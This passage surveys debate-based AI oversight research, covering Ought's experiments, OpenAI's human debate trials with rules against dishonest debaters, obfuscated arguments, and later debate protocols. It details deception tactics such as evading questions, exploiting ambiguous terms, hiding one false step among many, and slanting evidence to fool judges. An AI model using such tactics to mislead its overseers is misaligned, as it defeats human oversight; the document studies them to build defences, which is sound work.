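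Ought had tried none of these changes when it published the report, and said it couldn't be confident they would work. It had already ended its work on factored evaluation at the end of 2019, and went on to build Elicit, at first a tool to help people make forecasts. Evans (2020) shared the report on the forum LessWrong in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*. The commenter Wei Dai responded that the results "do not seem very conclusive" and asked what had become of the further experiments. Jungwon Byun, who co-wrote the report and posts as jungofthewon, was later asked whether anyone was still researching this way of dividing up reasoning, and replied, "Outside of Elicit, not sure."

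## OpenAI's physics debates and the tactics of dishonest debaters (2019)

In Ought's film-review experiment, an expert could rebut an argument only by quoting the review. In OpenAI's debates in late 2019, both sides could write in their own words, but dishonest debaters still found ways to avoid losing. Much of what Barnes and colleagues published in February 2020 describes these tactics and the rules they devised against them.

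Two debaters who understood a problem from *Thinking Physics* argued about it in front of a judge who didn't. One argued honestly for the correct answer, while the other defended a clearly worse one. Barnes and colleagues wanted judges to identify the correct answer more than 90% of the time, taking at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide.

The puzzle about floating ice with an air bubble inside became a recurring example, usually as an iceberg in a tub of water. The correct answer is that the water level stays the same when the ice melts. A floating object displaces its own weight in water, and the ice melts into that same weight of water. The bubble makes no difference because air weighs almost nothing.

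The following figures are invented to illustrate the arguments below. Suppose the iceberg consists of 1,000 ml of ice, weighing 900 g, and a large air bubble. To float, it has to push aside 900 g of water, which is 900 ml, so 900 ml of the iceberg lies below the waterline. Suppose half of this submerged volume is ice and half is air. When the ice melts, it turns into 900 ml of water, which exactly fills the space the submerged part occupied.

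The debaters had to understand why an answer was right, not just know that it was. A question about slinkies (coiled spring toys) did not meet this requirement. Videos clearly showed what a slinky does, but neither the debaters nor the experimenters could easily find a convincing explanation.

### From crowd workers to careful judges

The team first planned a more conventional experiment. Debaters would take turns writing statements of up to 350 characters, and many workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks, would judge the transcripts. The team would compare the judges' accuracy with how often judges were right before reading anything and, as a harder baseline, how often they were right after reading a single explanation, which might support either the correct or an incorrect answer.

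The workers tried to finish as fast as possible, and the team worried that it would get poor data even if it screened for smart workers. The team therefore switched to better judges who could interact with the debaters. The debates still didn't work reliably, even when very smart and motivated judges spent about an hour on them. Careless judging could no longer explain the failures, so the team focused on the rules.

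It also replaced the statistical comparisons with the 90% target. Barnes and colleagues wanted honesty to have a clear and systematic advantage, which a small improvement over a baseline wouldn't show. A high target is also quicker to test. If judges' true accuracy is 60%, they have about a 5% chance of getting nine or more right in ten debates, so ten debates will usually be enough to show that the procedure is inadequate. Showing that 60% is better than guessing takes about 200 debates.

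From then on, the team mostly used its own people. They ran debates, worked out why a dishonest debater had succeeded, changed the rules and tried again. If a set of rules held up, they planned to attack it with harder questions, outside testers and bounties. Barnes told Filan that "experiments is a slightly strong word" for this, and described it as fiddling around with people who pretended to be the models and played to win.

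Barnes and colleagues reported examples but no accuracy figures, so nobody outside the team can tell how close the judges came to 90%. The examples are good evidence that a tactic works, since a few successes are enough to show that, but much weaker evidence that a new rule stops it.

The team later went back to crowd workers, this time from a service called Positly, and again got poor judgements. It then introduced a screening test, which Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* in December 2020. Judges had to answer all five critical reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong. The second condition ensured that the debate problems would still be hard for them.

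### Dodging the question

For debate to work, the honest debater must be able to find the flaw in a false argument and keep the discussion on it until the judge can see it. In free-text debates, dishonest debaters often prevented this by ignoring questions, pretending to misunderstand them, or calling them too vague to answer. Judges lost track of which objections a debater had dealt with. Often, both sides just repeated slightly different versions of their most persuasive point.

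In one debate about floating ice, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the density of the ice varied from place to place. To avoid answering, the dishonest debater asked what "varying" meant and whether the overall density was supposed to stay constant, then asked the honest debater to explain something else. This gained time and changed the subject, but the judge had no good reason to penalise the request for clarification, because an honest person might have made it too.

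The incentive to do this doesn't depend on the details of these debates. Kovařík and Carey (2019) proposed a deliberately simple mathematical model of debate in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* and argued that even this model captures the incentives to confuse the judge and to stall to avoid losing.

A more attentive judge wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. Barnes gave Filan the example of two physicists who each say the other has made a mistake. Someone who knows no physics can't tell which alleged mistake to examine, however closely they listen. But the physicists know which mistake is real, and the rules can use that knowledge.

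The team replaced free text with rounds that narrow the debate to one disputed claim:

1. Both debaters write an argument at the same time. It consists of two to four claims supporting their position, and the whole thing must fit into 250 characters.
2. Each debater objects to the other's argument, again in at most 250 characters. An objection can target a single claim or the way the claims fit together.
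3. Each debater either concedes an objection or challenges it.
4. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round, in which one debater defends the original claim and the other defends the objection.
5. When no challenged objection remains, or the debate reaches a fixed number of rounds, the judge decides who won the final round. That debater wins the whole debate.

Barnes and colleagues illustrate this with prime numbers. The dishonest debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20, and the honest debater objects that there are eight. In the next round they dispute whether there are five primes up to 10 or four, and in the round after that, whether there are two primes between 5 and 10 or one. The judge only has to settle this last, small question, and the dishonest debater can't avoid it by talking about the primes above 10.

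The team also helped judges by telling them in the instructions that exactly one debater was trying to be helpful and make true claims. A judge could therefore accept any claim on which both debaters agreed, and could look for convincing evidence of a lie, which is often easier than weighing two whole arguments. This only works if judges follow the instructions. Barnes told Filan that the team had basically assumed they would, although a debater could try to talk a judge out of following them, for example by threatening that the judge will suffer horribly for choosing the other answer.

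The team also had to decide who chooses the objection for the next round. Under the February 2020 rules, the dishonest debater could choose, which made the test harder for the honest one. If a random debater chose instead, a dishonest one could return to the same question on every turn, and the debate might never end. The team's later rules made a debater give up a small part of their score for the right to choose. An honest debater can do this several times, because the opposing argument does contain a flaw and winning makes up for the lost points. A dishonest debater who keeps searching an honest argument never finds a flaw, so they don't recover the points.

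Concessions remained a problem. If a debate ended because one side had conceded every objection, the team told judges to assume that the conceded objections were probably valid and that no obvious ones were missing. But a dishonest debater with a 10% chance of winning gains by raising any objection with a better than 10% chance of success, and an honest debater may concede a weak objection because contesting it is riskier than accepting it. A concession doesn't reliably show that an objection was valid, so Barnes and colleagues were fairly sure that their instruction to judges was wrong.

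### True claims with a misleading upshot

Barnes and colleagues found that dishonest arguments often broke a problem down in the wrong way and then filled in the parts with true claims, so a dishonest debater doesn't have to say anything false.

Here is an invented argument about the iceberg that has this form. The bubble takes up space below the waterline. When the ice melts, the air escapes and no longer displaces any water. All of this is true, and it suggests that the water level falls. But the argument leaves out the meltwater, which fills the space that the ice and the air took up.

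This tactic worked best when the dishonest debater controlled how everyone approached the question. If they presented their framework persuasively, the honest debater had to spend the debate attacking it, and seemed to do worse than when making a positive case. Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, had a related worry, because building an argument and attacking one are known to be unequal tasks in policy debate, a competitive format for students. The team therefore had both debaters write at the same time and let each make their own case and attack the other's.

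Narrowing the debate to one claim can make a misleading argument harder to answer. None of the three claims about the bubble is false, so an honest debater who has to dispute one of them will lose. The February rules dealt with this by allowing objections to an argument's overall structure. By December 2020, Barnes and Christiano had made this explicit by having every argument include an extra question about which answer the claims in that round supported. They called this meta-debate. The honest debater can accept all three claims and debate the extra question instead, where the dispute is about the missing meltwater.

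Meta-debate would also have given Ought's honest expert a way to object to the false claim about the banned film.

Barnes and Christiano also switched from asking judges whether claims were true to asking which of two answers to a question was better. It isn't always clear whether a claim is true or false. For example, France has no king, so "the king of France is bald" could be false or something else.

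### A phrase with two meanings

Short rounds also made it easier for a dishonest debater to use a vague phrase and decide later what it meant, because 250 characters are too few to define an unfamiliar concept precisely.

Suppose a debater argues for a false conclusion, Y, by claiming that X is true and that X implies Y. X has two possible meanings, one that is true but doesn't imply Y and one that implies Y but is false. The debater adopts the first meaning if the opponent disputes X, and the second if the opponent disputes the step from X to Y. Either defence sounds reasonable on its own, and the judge of a single narrow dispute hears only one of them.

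The iceberg debates produced a real case. The dishonest debater argued that the iceberg sinks lower once its air has escaped, which increases its displacement and makes the water spill over. An object's displacement is the volume of water it pushes aside. With the figures from earlier, the iceberg changes like this:

| Below the waterline | Before the air escapes | After the air escapes |
|---|---|---|
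| Ice | 450 ml | 900 ml |
| Air | 450 ml | 0 ml |
| Ice and air together | 900 ml | 900 ml |

The ice's weight doesn't change, so the iceberg as a whole always displaces 900 ml of water. But once the air has gone, all 900 ml below the waterline has to be ice.

The dishonest debater's argument has two steps and uses "the iceberg" in two senses, neither of which makes both steps true. The first step is that the iceberg's displacement increases. If the honest debater disputes this, the dishonest debater takes "the iceberg" to mean only the ice, and the ice below the waterline has doubled from 450 ml to 900 ml. The second step is that the increase makes the water spill over. If the honest debater disputes that, the dishonest debater takes "the iceberg" to mean the ice and the air together. An increase in their combined displacement would raise the water, but their combined displacement doesn't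 increase.

The honest debater could try to explain to the judge that the original argument requires the total displacement to rise, while the defence covers only the part due to the ice. Barnes and colleagues found that this didn't work reliably. The explanation is hard to fit into the space available and hard for a judge to follow. The judge also can't rule against anyone who speaks ambiguously, because the honest debater will inevitably do so too.

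Asking the dishonest debater what they mean would resolve this case, but not every case. The phrase "displacement due to the iceberg" has several other ambiguities. It might refer to the volume of ice under water, or to the larger volume of water that the iceberg's weight pushes aside. "Weight" is also ambiguous, because air slightly buoys up the iceberg. Each clarification adds text for the judge to read and may introduce new vague terms. The dishonest debater can exploit any ambiguity that remains when the space runs out.

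### Questioning an earlier copy

The team responded by adding cross-examination, which lets a debater question a copy of the opponent as the opponent was immediately after writing a statement. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument later came under attack, so it can't choose whichever meaning is convenient. Questions and answers are limited to 200 characters each. They take place outside the main debate, and the judge reads only the parts that a debater quotes. The questioner can ask the same thing about ten times and choose which answer to quote.

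In the iceberg debate, the honest debater asks a copy whether "the iceberg's displacement" means the volume of ice and air below the waterline, or only the ice. What the honest debater does next depends on the answer:

- If the copy usually says that it means only the ice, the honest debater disputes the step from increased displacement to spilled water. More ice under water doesn't mean that the total displacement has risen.
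- If the copy usually says that it means the ice and the air, the honest debater disputes the claim that the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases. The air doesn't sink lower in the water. It escapes.
- If the copy refuses to answer or rejects both options, the honest debater rephrases the question to meet any reasonable complaint. If the copy is still evasive, the honest debater quotes its replies to show the judge.

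The copy could also answer at random, but then the honest debater can quote two contradictory answers. If both answers are equally likely, ten replies will all match only about once in 500 attempts.

The same method works on the primes. To reach a total of five, the dishonest debater claims that there are three primes up to 5 (2, 3 and 5) and two between 5 and 10, which counts 5 twice. When the honest debater asks what "between" means, the dishonest debater says that it excludes 5. That makes the second claim false, because 7 is the only prime left. If the dishonest debater had said that "between" includes 5, the honest debater would have disputed the addition.

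Barnes originally wanted debaters to write down in advance every claim they might need, but told Filan this was impossible because an opponent would be trying to think of a question they hadn't prepared for. Chelsea Voss, who had worked on a similar mechanism in complexity theory, suggested questioning a version of the debater that lacked the later knowledge. In effect, this makes debaters commit to their answers without having to write them all down.

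Barnes hoped for stronger assurance than people's failed attempts to break the rules. She wanted arguments that a rule eliminates a whole class of strategies, and there is such an argument for cross-examination. In the mathematical version of debate that Irving and colleagues introduced, cross-examination expands the range of questions a judge can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems for which a computer could check a proposed solution in time that grows exponentially with the problem's length.

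The proof is like a dispute about the result of an enormous computation. The dishonest debater states a false result and describes the state of the computer halfway through. One half of the computation must then contain an error, and the honest debater wants to identify which half. But the state is too long to write out, so the judge sees only a vague description. After a few rounds, the descriptions at the start, middle and end of a section are all vague. The dishonest debater can make either half of the section look correct by changing how they interpret these descriptions.

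Cross-examination commits the dishonest debater to the details of the computation. The honest debater can ask a copy of the dishonest debater from the start of the debate for any single digit of any state, and the copy can't know which half is in dispute. If the copy's answers are consistent, the honest debater can treat them as a complete record and keep halving the computation until only one wrong step is left, with few enough digits for the judge to read. If the dishonest debater changes one of those digits at the last moment, the honest debater quotes the copy's earlier answer.

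This argument assumes that the honest debater knows what the copy would say. Barnes and colleagues expected AI debaters to know this because both would be copies of one model. One reader objected that two copies might learn different things if each concentrated on its own case. The reply was that the debaters could share their internal computations as well as their training.

The argument also assumes that debaters have unlimited computing power, and the team's next problem was arguments too long for either debater to check. Even without that difficulty, Barnes and colleagues thought that some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat cross-examination. They also worried about how cross-examination would affect training. A dishonest debater benefits from giving answers that all its own copies will repeat but that the opponent can't predict. Since the opponent is also a copy,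 it can predict any answer the copies can coordinate on. The researchers suspected that the game has no stable solution, so training might produce strange behaviour.

Their practical evidence was that the rule "seems promising" in several examples. They gave no comparison of debates with and without it.

### How people imitated copies

OpenAI could save a copy of a model but not of a person, so Barnes and colleagues designed two substitutes.

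The first was good-faith backtracking. Debaters were to tell each other as much as possible about what they meant before the dispute developed. If an answer under cross-examination surprised the questioner, the debate went back to the round with the original statement. The person who had answered confirmed what they meant, and the debate was replayed from there. Suppose the honest debater disputes the claim that the iceberg's displacement increases because they expect "the iceberg" to include the air, then learns that it meant only the ice. They can go back and dispute the other step instead. If a debate ends without backtracking, both debaters have correctly predicted every answer they wanted to use, which is equivalent to having committed to those answers at the start.

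A debater who expected to lose could keep backtracking and prevent a verdict. The procedure therefore relied on the dishonest debater to cooperate with the rules while lying about physics, so it is unclear how well it represents debate with a model that wouldn't cooperate.

The second substitute used teams of two, with one member of each team out of the room. The two debaters could write notes for each other about what they meant, which the judge wouldn't see. If the honest debater suspected that an answer had changed to suit the dispute, they could challenge it:

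1. The dishonest debater's teammate comes in, reads the debate and notes only up to the original statement, and answers the same question.
2. The honest debater's teammate then reads the whole debate and sees both answers, without knowing who gave which.
3. If this teammate correctly guesses which answer came from the person who had been outside, the honest team wins.

A changed answer should be easy to spot. For example, if the dispute is about whether displacement increases, the convenient answer is "only the ice", but somebody who didn't know about the dispute might well have said "the ice and the air".

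Barnes and colleagues hadn't tested the team version when they published it. A reader soon pointed out that a team that expects to lose before the judge should issue a challenge even if it suspects nothing, because a blind guess is right half the time. In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano described a simpler version in which the absent teammate just answers the cross-examination questions. This gives debaters a reason to leave clear notes about what they mean, but Barnes and Christiano gave no results for it either.

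### Truthful evidence with a hidden slant

Meta-debate deals with true claims that favour the wrong answer. A debater defending the right answer may also slant the evidence, for a purpose unrelated to winning. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) studied this possibility mathematically in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*. In their example, a debater correctly shows that a bridge is unsafe but selects evidence that subtly points to neglected maintenance as the cause.

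Their proof uses a formal version of debate in which one debater reports the probability of each step in a long, partly random computation. The opponent can stop the debate and dispute a report, and the judge then checks that report by sampling. Sampling gives only an estimate, so the judge has to tolerate small errors. The debater can exploit this by making every report slightly too high if some hidden fact is true, and slightly too low if it is false.

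Holland and colleagues prove that if the bias is small enough, the debater's chance of winning against an honest opponent stays within about one and a half percentage points of the probability that the computation itself gives the answer "yes". But the biases add up over the steps, so the information that the transcript reveals about the hidden fact grows at least in proportion to the number of steps times the square of the bias, until there is little left to reveal.

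This takes a very long transcript. The theorem covers only biases smaller than 1 in 2,400, and for some computations only much smaller ones. By a rough calculation, if each step is close to an even chance, a reader would need nearly six million steps to infer the hidden fact with 98% accuracy. OpenAI's debates were far shorter, with only a few rounds of 250 characters.

The theorem also proves less than the bridge example might suggest. It concerns only how much the transcript of an honest-looking debate reveals about the hidden fact, not whether a slanted argument leads the judge to the wrong verdict or to a false belief about that fact. By this measure, a debater who always blamed poor maintenance, whatever had really damaged the bridge, would reveal nothing about the cause. The result was not tested with people or AI systems.

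As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues suggest letting the opponent dispute not only a single report but also a recent series of reports whose errors consistently lean the same way. For biases above a certain size, the biased debater then wins at most one in 150 debates, while an unbiased debater defending a correct claim still wins at least three in five. A longer series exposes smaller biases, but the judge has more reports to check.

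## Arguments whose flaw neither debater can find (OpenAI, 2020)

Cross-examination helps an honest debater who knows where a false argument goes wrong. But in December 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that an equally able opponent couldn't find. They called this an obfuscated argument and had no remedy for it.

Geoffrey Irving and others had warned years earlier, on theoretical grounds, that real debaters, unlike the ones in the proofs, might be unable to work out their best move. OpenAI observed that people could create this situation in ordinary-language debates about physics, with arguments that looked much like honest ones.

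### A debate about two pipes

The problem had come up in 2019, when Beth Barnes argued both sides of a debate about whether water squirts further from one of two pipes than from the other. Her honest argument was that, without friction, water must squirt equally far from both pipes, because otherwise somebody could build a perpetual motion machine.

Her dishonest argument used Bernoulli's principle:

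1. At a given height, the pressure in a fluid is lower where the fluid flows faster.
2. The pressure is therefore higher in one pipe than in the other.
3. Higher pressure makes water squirt further.
4. Water from the pipe with the higher pressure therefore squirts further.

Barnes was fairly sure this was wrong. Any real difference between the pipes had to come from friction or some other loss of energy, and Bernoulli's principle assumes there is none. But she couldn't say which step contained the mistake, although she had written all of them. Cross-examination would not have helped, since the dishonest debater had no hidden knowledge to reveal.

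A judge might still have preferred the perpetual motion argument because it was simpler. Barnes and colleagues didn't want to rely on that preference, because the judge would then have to weigh two whole arguments about an unfamiliar subject.

They called this the long computation problem, and one of their examples involves counting. In the debate about primes below a billion, Bob could always tell which half of the range contained Alice's error. Suppose instead that both debaters know the exact total for a large range, but can count only short stretches of it and must estimate the rest with a rough formula. Alice overstates the total by 8 (an invented figure) and spreads the excess evenly over the two halves. The formula is too rough to show that either half is wrong, so Bob has to pick one at random. Alice then splits that half's excess the same way. After ten splits there are 1,024 stretches,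 and only about eight contain an error, so Bob reaches one of those less than 1% of the time.

### Hiding one false step among a thousand

Barnes and Christiano give a general recipe for obfuscated arguments. The dishonest debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if their answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. The subclaim must be substantial enough to support the answer and must sound like something an honest debater would say. The debater then asserts the subclaim, asserts that it implies the answer, and defends both assertions in the same way. After many repetitions, they are either defending something true or have made so many false assumptions that the wrong answer follows easily.

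A version in formal logic shows why this works. There, "A ⇒ F" means "if A, then F" and is false only when A is true and F is false.

Suppose the dishonest debater has to defend F, which both debaters know to be false. They choose a statement A that, as far as either debater knows, is as likely to be true as false. Then they make two claims:

- (1) A
- (2) A ⇒ F

Together these claims prove F, which is false, so they can't both be true. Claim 1 is false if A is false, and claim 2 is false if A is true, because it then leads from a true statement to a false one. Exactly one claim is therefore false, and neither debater knows which.

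In the next round, the dishonest debater defends claim 1 using another 50% statement, B, and claim 2 using another, C:

- (1.1) B ⇒ A
- (1.2) (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A
- (2.1) C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)
- (2.2) (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F)

Claims 1.1 and 1.2 together prove claim 1, and claims 2.1 and 2.2 together prove claim 2. Again, only one of the four is false:

| A | B or C | The only false claim | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
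| False | B is true | 1.1 | 25% |
| False | B is false | 1.2 | 25% |
| True | C is true | 2.1 | 25% |
| True | C is false | 2.2 | 25% |

In the first row, A is false and B is true. Claim 1.1 leads from a true statement to a false one, so it is false. Claim 1.2 starts from claim 1.1, which is false, so claim 1.2 is true. Claims 2.1 and 2.2 both end in "A ⇒ F", which is true because A is false. Both claims are therefore true, since an implication that ends in a true statement is always true. If B is false instead, claim 1.1 is true, and claim 1.2 is false because it now leads from a true statement to a false one.

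When A is true, the error is in the other branch. Claims 1.1 and 1.2 both end in A, so both are true. "A ⇒ F" is false, and C determines which of 2.1 and 2.2 is false, just as B did for 1.1 and 1.2.

The dishonest debater uses "B ⇒ A" rather than B because a false B would add an error even where A was true. With "B ⇒ A", a true claim always splits into two true claims, and a false claim into one true and one false. The argument therefore contains exactly one false step however often the debater repeats the procedure, provided they stop and count only the final steps.

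After *d* rounds there are 2^*d* final steps, and each is equally likely to be the false one. Ten rounds give 1,024 steps, so checking one at random finds the error about once in 1,000 attempts. The honest debater does no better by following the debate down from the top, because they have to guess the right half ten times in a row. They will nearly always dispute a true step, and a judge who examines it carefully will rightly decide against them.

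Real physics arguments are less tidy, and an honest debater may have some idea of which half looks suspicious. But a small advantage isn't enough to find the error reliably. A debater who picks the right half 70% of the time at each split reaches the error in only about 3% of ten-round debates, and one who picks it 90% of the time reaches it in about 35%. To reach it in 90% of debates, they would have to pick correctly about 99% of the time.

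### Why judges can't simply distrust long arguments

The honest debater can only say that some step in such an argument must be wrong and that each step has a small chance of being the wrong one. A dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is sound. In both cases, the judge sees one debater defend a complicated argument and the other insist that it contains a mistake. Checking individual steps rarely reveals which case it is, because almost all the steps in an obfuscated argument are correct too.

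Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes whose values have not been published. The honest debater says a mathematical test shows that the number has smaller factors, and gives a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater divides the range in which a factor could lie into two parts and claims that neither part contains one. The honest debater can't say which claim is false without finding a factor. The dishonest debater replies that the proof also contains a mistake, and that they can't find it either.

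In this case the honest debater could probably still win. Checking a fairly short proof is much easier than factoring RSA-2048, so a judge should expect a competent opponent to find a mistake in the proof if there is one. Barnes and Christiano chose the example for its simplicity and didn't think it would make debate fail in practice. The problem arises when the honest debater can't give the judge such a reason. They may not know whether an opponent would have found a mistake, or may know only from experience that they can't put into an argument.

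Length is a poor warning sign because honest arguments about physics also grow long. Barnes and Christiano wrote out part of an honest argument about three floating icebergs, and it had more than 20 questions by the time one branch reached a claim small enough for the judge. The honest debater would probably have lost the debate because of one of those questions, whose author hadn't considered which Wikipedia quotes would be available to support the answer. Another honest argument had around 30 questions when less than half of it was written.

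Judges can't require debaters to give their real reasons either. An expert may reach an answer quickly using shortcuts learned from experience. To convince a layperson, the expert has to justify each shortcut or write a longer argument that doesn't need it. An honest argument may therefore look quite unlike the expert's own reasoning.

By December 2020, the rules let debaters give probabilities, which an honest debater needs when they are unsure about a step. The team could no longer declare the debater with the better answer the winner, because if a claim is 98% likely to be true and the dishonest debater says 99.99%, the dishonest answer looks better 98% of the time. The team therefore scored debaters on the accuracy of their probabilities. They also had each debater answer an opponent's question as if the opponent's earlier answers were right. In the logic example, the honest debater could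 then say that A is 50% likely and that, if A is true, "A ⇒ F" is certainly false.

These rules let the honest debater describe the contradiction accurately, but Barnes and Christiano say the rules don't solve the problem. In one of the honest arguments, the two debaters' probabilities for the final claims were never further apart than about 100% and 96%. Suppose the honest debater says 99.9% and the opponent says 96%. Under a logarithmic scoring rule, a common way of rewarding accurate probabilities, the honest debater scores better only if the judge is more than about 98.9% sure that the claim is true. Barnes and Christiano thought it was probably unreasonable to expect a judge to be that certain.

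### What debate could still check

If debaters can't reliably find the flaws in a large argument, judges can trust only arguments whose flaws a random search would find. Such an argument must be either short enough to search or robust enough to remain correct unless it contains many errors. One reader suggested that both debaters write out their complete arguments in language the judge understands, then quote the passages they dispute. Barnes replied that this works only when the arguments are short enough to write out.

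In the mathematical version, this is a much weaker result. If debaters are limited to polynomial computation, judges can trust conclusions in MA, the class of problems where a polynomial-time judge who can make random choices can check a written proof. The team had hoped for PSPACE and then NEXP, where the full argument can be exponentially long. If there is enough computing power to check every step, debate is unnecessary, because both sides can write out their full proofs and a model trained to imitate a human checker can go through them.

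Another reader suggested debating whether the opponent's argument was obfuscated. Barnes thought this was the obvious next step, but worried that debaters would struggle to defend their reasons for suspicion. An experienced physicist may feel that one approach to a problem will get messy and another won't, because they have solved many similar problems. She told Filan that she might find an argument about mechanics fishy from such experience, but would have no idea what a reasonable argument looked like in quantum physics.

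A debater could in principle defend such a feeling by citing the examples behind it. The debater would claim that the approach worked well on each half of the examples, and the opponent would dispute one of these two claims. But neither debater remembers every example, so the honest debater is again looking for an error in an argument too large to search.

Barnes and Christiano therefore turned to ways of checking what a model has learned from data directly. They thought that machine learning experiments or theoretical work would probably teach them more about this than further experiments with people. Barnes was no longer working on debate by the time of her interview with Filan.

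### Physics examples without a success rate

The main evidence that people can build obfuscated arguments is three example trees that Barnes and Christiano published, about a floating iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. Each tree breaks a physics question into subquestions, each with an honest and a dishonest answer. A tree is faulty if the dishonest answers to the subquestions don't together support the dishonest answer to the question above them, or if any dishonest answer is clearly worse than the honest one.

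As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, they could write a tree like this for every physics question they had been studying. At the early forks they couldn't tell which half contained the mistake, and they knew of no easier way to find it than examining every question in the tree. They also found the tactic in free-text debates, but it was less clear that it helped dishonest debaters there, because they could already win by being vague or changing the subject.

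The examples make the problem plausible but don't show how serious it is. Barnes and Christiano didn't report how often dishonest debaters won with such a tree. One reader noticed that the honest debater in the tree about the ball had doubted every part equally, like someone who knew only that the conclusion was false. The flaw may have been very well hidden, or the honest debater may not have looked for it long enough. The reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaw, and Barnes answered, "Not systematically".

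She was equally frank with Filan, saying that "we haven't robustly experimentally shown that you can in fact do this". The team had written a number of these arguments, looked them over and concluded that somebody with practice could become good at producing them. She didn't think that other people should necessarily be convinced, although she was pessimistic herself. (Whether models would be better at this than people is a further question.)

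A direct test would be to give the trees to other physicists for a fixed time and record how often they chose the faulty half at each fork. If they chose correctly about half the time, the flaws would be as well hidden as the logic example suggests. If they were nearly always correct, the honest debater in the original examples may just have needed more time or skill.

### The search for better liars and better judges

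In August 2020, Barnes called for outsiders to attack the protocol. The call was for people who were good at physics, very good at argument and deception, and who believed that some dishonest strategy ought to win. Barnes wanted them to be ruthless in the debates but cooperative in working out the rules of the experiment. They would face trained honest debaters, who OpenAI wanted to work at least five hours a week for two months or more. Most of the questions were harder puzzles from the early sections of *Thinking Physics*, plus a few paradoxes about probability and statistics.

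Barnes planned to begin with a few adversaries because she expected the pilot to expose faults in the experiment unrelated to debate itself. If the team fixed those and still hadn't found a problem in the debate mechanism, it would probably recruit more people or offer prizes for dishonest wins.

It is unclear whether OpenAI ever offered the prizes. In their December report, Barnes and Christiano thank contractors for taking part in experiments but don't mention prizes. By then the team had also found a serious problem in the mechanism, so the conditions under which Barnes had planned to offer the prizes may never have been met.

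The team also tried to rule out less interesting reasons for a wrong verdict. Under the August plan, judges recruited through Mechanical Turk had five minutes to assess the final round. Besides the screening test for judges, Barnes and Christiano added a "question-definer", who settled disputes about what a physics problem meant. The question-definer knew about as much physics as a judge and saw neither the debate nor the answer, so debaters could ask which simplifications to make without learning anything that favoured one side.

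These measures make it easier to interpret a debate that goes wrong, but they can't defeat an obfuscated argument, because the judge still depends on the honest debater to point to the faulty step.

### Protocols that don't require finding the flaw

Theorists have since designed debates in which the honest side can answer a false argument without knowing where the flaw is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed one, prover-estimator debate, in 2025. The prover breaks a claim into subclaims, and the estimator says how likely each one is to be true. The prover then chooses one estimate to challenge, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

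In an obfuscated argument of 1,024 steps with one false step, the estimator can give each step a 99.9% chance of being true, which is about right, without knowing which one is false. A lying prover gains only by recognising which estimates are too high or too low. But the prover doesn't know where the error is either, so their challenges do no better than chance.

This protection has a drawback for honest provers. Suppose all 1,024 steps are true, and the conclusion is true only if every step is. A dishonest estimator can still call each step 99.9% likely. Treating the steps as independent then makes the conclusion only about 36% likely, even though each estimate is off by just 0.1 percentage points. The guarantee for honest provers therefore assumes that their arguments are stable, meaning that very small errors about the subclaims don't change the verdict on the main claim.

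Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, keep this assumption but prove a stronger result. In prover-estimator debate, the estimator's best reply may depend on how the prover lies, and the protection against lies holds on average over many questions. In the newer protocol, the honest strategy is best for each debater on every question, whatever the other debater does.

Alice breaks her claim into subclaims and says which of them are true. If Bob shows that her conclusion depends too much on individual subclaims, she loses at once. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues with that subclaim until it reaches one a human can judge.

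Suppose a claim is true if most of the 99 published papers on a subject support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so Alice must be wrong about at least 17 of her 66. If Bob checks one of the 66 at random, he has about a 1 in 4 chance of catching an error. If Alice had said only 50, a single error could change the result, and a random check might have only a 1 in 50 chance of finding it.

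Li and colleagues measure this with fractional block sensitivity, written ρ. If Alice's conclusion is false, the best chance Bob can guarantee of picking a false subclaim, wherever the errors are, is 1/ρ. For the 66 papers, ρ is about 4. The protocol sets a limit on ρ, and Alice loses if her argument exceeds it. Over *d* layers, Bob catches a lie with probability at least 1/ρ^*d* in each run of the debate.

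With three layers of 99 subclaims, there are 970,299 final claims. If ρ is at most 4 throughout, Bob catches a lie in at least one of every 64 runs on average, so about 300 runs give him a 99% chance of catching it. Each run needs only one human judgement.

This does not help when every step of an argument must be true. If a claim needs both of its two subclaims, ρ is 2. Over ten layers, Bob's guaranteed chance is 1 in 2^10, or 1 in 1,024, the same as checking a final step at random. A limit below 2 would immediately defeat the obfuscated argument, but also every honest argument of the same form.

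Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can avoid the need for so many human judgements if it uses human judgement only by asking questions and receiving answers. Being right about such a 1,024-step argument at least 90% of the time requires at least 820 human judgements, even with an honest Bob to help. The bound assumes that each final step is a separate question whose answer can't be inferred from the others.

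Both protocols can therefore stop obfuscated lies from winning, but they don't solve the problem Barnes and Christiano described, which was distinguishing those lies from honest arguments that are equally long and fragile. An honest debater needs a sturdier argument and, in the newer protocol, the correct answer to every subclaim in it. For the floating iceberg, a sturdier argument might give several independent reasons why the water level stays the same, so that a mistake in one wouldn't change the answer. The honest debaters of 2020 tended to write arguments that depended on many steps all being right, but sturdier ones may have existed for the same puzzles.

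## Written arguments for wrong answers to reading questions (New York University, 2022)

OpenAI's team could say which tactics fooled judges but not how often. In 2022, a group at New York University replaced long exchanges with short written arguments for right and wrong answers, and measured how often judges chose correctly with and without them. In two studies, the arguments didn't help the judges.

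The questions came from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about texts of around 5,000 words, mostly science fiction stories. Sam Bowman, who led the group, explained the plan in *A Small Negative Result on Debate* (Bowman, 2022), a post on the AI Alignment Forum. He estimates that reading such a text takes about 20 minutes. People without a time limit answer about 90% of the questions correctly. The group wanted to know whether a judge could do as well without spending 20 minutes on the text, by relying on people who had read it.

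### One argument for each answer

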